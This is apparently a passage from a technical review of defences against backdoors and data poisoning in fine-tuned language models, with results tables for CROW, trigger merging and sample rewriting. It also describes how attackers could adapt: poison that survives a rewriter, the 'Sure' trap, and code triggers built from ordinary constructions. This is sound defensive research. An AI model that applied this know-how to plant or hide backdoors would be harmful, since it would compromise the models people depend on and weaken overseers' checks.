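Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so developers can use more elaborate defences. A simple defence is to lower the learning rate, which limits how much each sample can change the model. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, a sixteenfold reduction raised the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. That is still very few samples, and an attacker can respond by supplying more poison, as with the resistant settings that Mithridates looks for.

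CROW, published by Min and colleagues in 2025, trains the model on clean reference samples with an extra loss term that encourages its layers to behave consistently with one another despite small disturbances to the input. The idea is that a trigger causes abrupt changes from one layer to the next, which the extra term discourages.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested CROW alongside their own rival method. They used five attacks from an existing benchmark, all designed to make a model answer harmful requests. Averaged over four models, CROW reduced the attack success rate only from 74.6% to 68.6%. On Qwen-2.5-7B it raised the rate from 68.7% to 76.1%. It also nearly doubled the total running time, from 4.7 to 9.2 minutes in one test. CROW may work better than it did here, because researchers presenting a competing method have little incentive to tune the older one carefully.

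### Merging the attacker's trigger with the defender's

Another defence deliberately adds more backdoors. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, assume that a model represents different backdoors in a similar way internally. If so, a defender who plants a known backdoor and then removes it might remove the attacker's unknown one too. The procedure has two stages:

1. Choose four triggers and pair each with a meaningless string of words. Put each pair into 1% of the training data, then fine-tune the model on everything, including any poison from the attacker.
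2. Take 128 samples that someone has checked by hand and add the defender's triggers to them. Train the model to give the correct answers anyway.

The second stage minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an instruction and $y$ is its correct answer. $x_d$ is the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and $y_d$ is the meaningless answer. The model assigns probability $\pi_\theta$ to an answer. The first term, $\text{CE}$, is the ordinary loss and preserves the model's abilities. The second term trains the model to make the correct answer more likely than the meaningless one when the trigger is present. $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$, set to 0.1, weights the second term.

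Kim and Lee used Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and poisoned 20% of it so that a trigger would make the model rude or abusive. They tried a rare word, an inserted sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style as triggers. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate and then clean accuracy, both averaged over the four triggers. Clean accuracy here means the share of 218 test instructions the model followed correctly.

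| Training | Llama2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.4% / 57.8% | 0.1% / 90.4% |
| Poison, no defence | 89.9% / 51.2% | 69.7% / 81.8% |
| Further fine-tuning on 128 clean samples | 67.0% / 53.3% | 46.8% / 84.8% |
| Mixing in parameters from a clean model | 33.1% / 53.7% | 15.6% / 86.3% |
| Merging triggers | 0.4% / 53.3% | 0.1% / 78.5% |

Merging triggers reduced attack success to the level of a model trained without poison. The second stage never used the attacker's triggers, which supports the assumption that the model represents the backdoors in similar ways. With the defence, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 12 points lower than when it was trained without poison, and 3 points lower than when it was trained with poison and no defence. Llama2-7B was slightly more accurate with the defence than without it.

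All four attacks are older than the defence, so these results give no evidence about an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker might look for a trigger or behaviour that the model represents differently from the defender's. The poisoning rate is also a concern, because twenty per cent of Alpaca is about 10,400 samples, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only tens of samples to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning. A backdoor learned from 50 samples might not merge with defensive backdoors learned from about 500 each.

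### Rewriting samples before training

Halloran and Bhatt's own method rewrites every sample before fine-tuning, so it does not need to detect which ones are poisoned. This is cleaning rather than robust training, but it is a useful comparison. For each training sample, the method finds the most similar texts in a trusted collection. It gives the sample and these texts to a language model with instructions to produce a safe version, then uses that version for training.

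| Model | No defence | CROW | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.5% | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.1% | 63.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.7% | 76.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 66.3% | 44.6% |
| Average | 74.6% | 68.6% | 30.7% |

Without the trusted examples, attacks still succeeded 40.2% of the time on average after rewriting. To measure how rewriting affected the models' abilities, the researchers rewrote a clean instruction dataset, fine-tuned each model on it and ran seven standard benchmarks. Average scores stayed the same or rose slightly, and the largest drop on any one benchmark was 1.2 points. Total running time increased by 38.5% in one test.

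A success rate of 30.7% is still high. Kim and Lee report much lower rates for merging triggers, but with different attacks, datasets and target behaviours, so the figures are not comparable. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that rewriting with trusted examples is more likely to produce a harmless sample than rewriting without them. The proof sets no upper bound on how many poisoned samples remain, so it is not a certificate.

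The five attacks were not designed to survive rewriting. An attacker who knows which rewriter a company uses could run candidate samples through it and submit those that still work. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes poison that could be hard to rewrite safely because it contains no harmful answer to remove. The attack pairs requests containing a trigger with only a word of agreement, such as "Sure", and the fine-tuned model then supplies the harmful content itself.

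Graf and colleagues found a similar weakness in the rewriting that some developers already apply to pretraining data. Rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims survived, because a good rewriter preserves meaning. Documents that state a false rule about file paths might survive for the same reason, though Graf and colleagues did not test them. The rewriter is itself a trained model, so malware that tampered with it could add poison to every sample it rewrites.

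Combining several defences may be necessary. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested defences against attacks at different stages, including tampering with a model before fine-tuning and poisoning the fine-tuning data. Defences built for one stage rarely worked against attacks at another. The researchers also found that entirely harmless samples can weaken a model's safety training, so a company that removes all the poison still has to test the finished model.

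### Triggers made of ordinary code

Poison in program code can also survive cleaning, because there are many ways to write the same program. Earlier attacks on code models inserted a trigger, such as an odd variable name or a piece of code that never runs. A company can remove these triggers by renaming variables consistently and deleting unused code. Ye and colleagues instead replaced common constructions with rarer ones that do the same thing, such as a different kind of loop. The program still works and contains no extra code to delete.

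Tests of this attack covered five tasks in six programming languages, with models including CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was often above 93%, and performance on ordinary code fell by less than 1%. Such an attack could cause a model that checks programs for defects to pass a defective program because of how its loops are written. Automated defences detected these triggers at least 25% less often on average than inserted ones, and human experts also found them harder to spot.

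Converting all code to one style before training is the obvious countermeasure. Ye and colleagues found that this can work but consider it impractical, since a company would have to cover every construction an attacker might choose. Asking a language model to standardise the code disrupted 63% of these triggers on average, compared with more than 97% of inserted ones. If code models also learn backdoors from a roughly constant number of samples, the remaining 37% could be enough to implant one.
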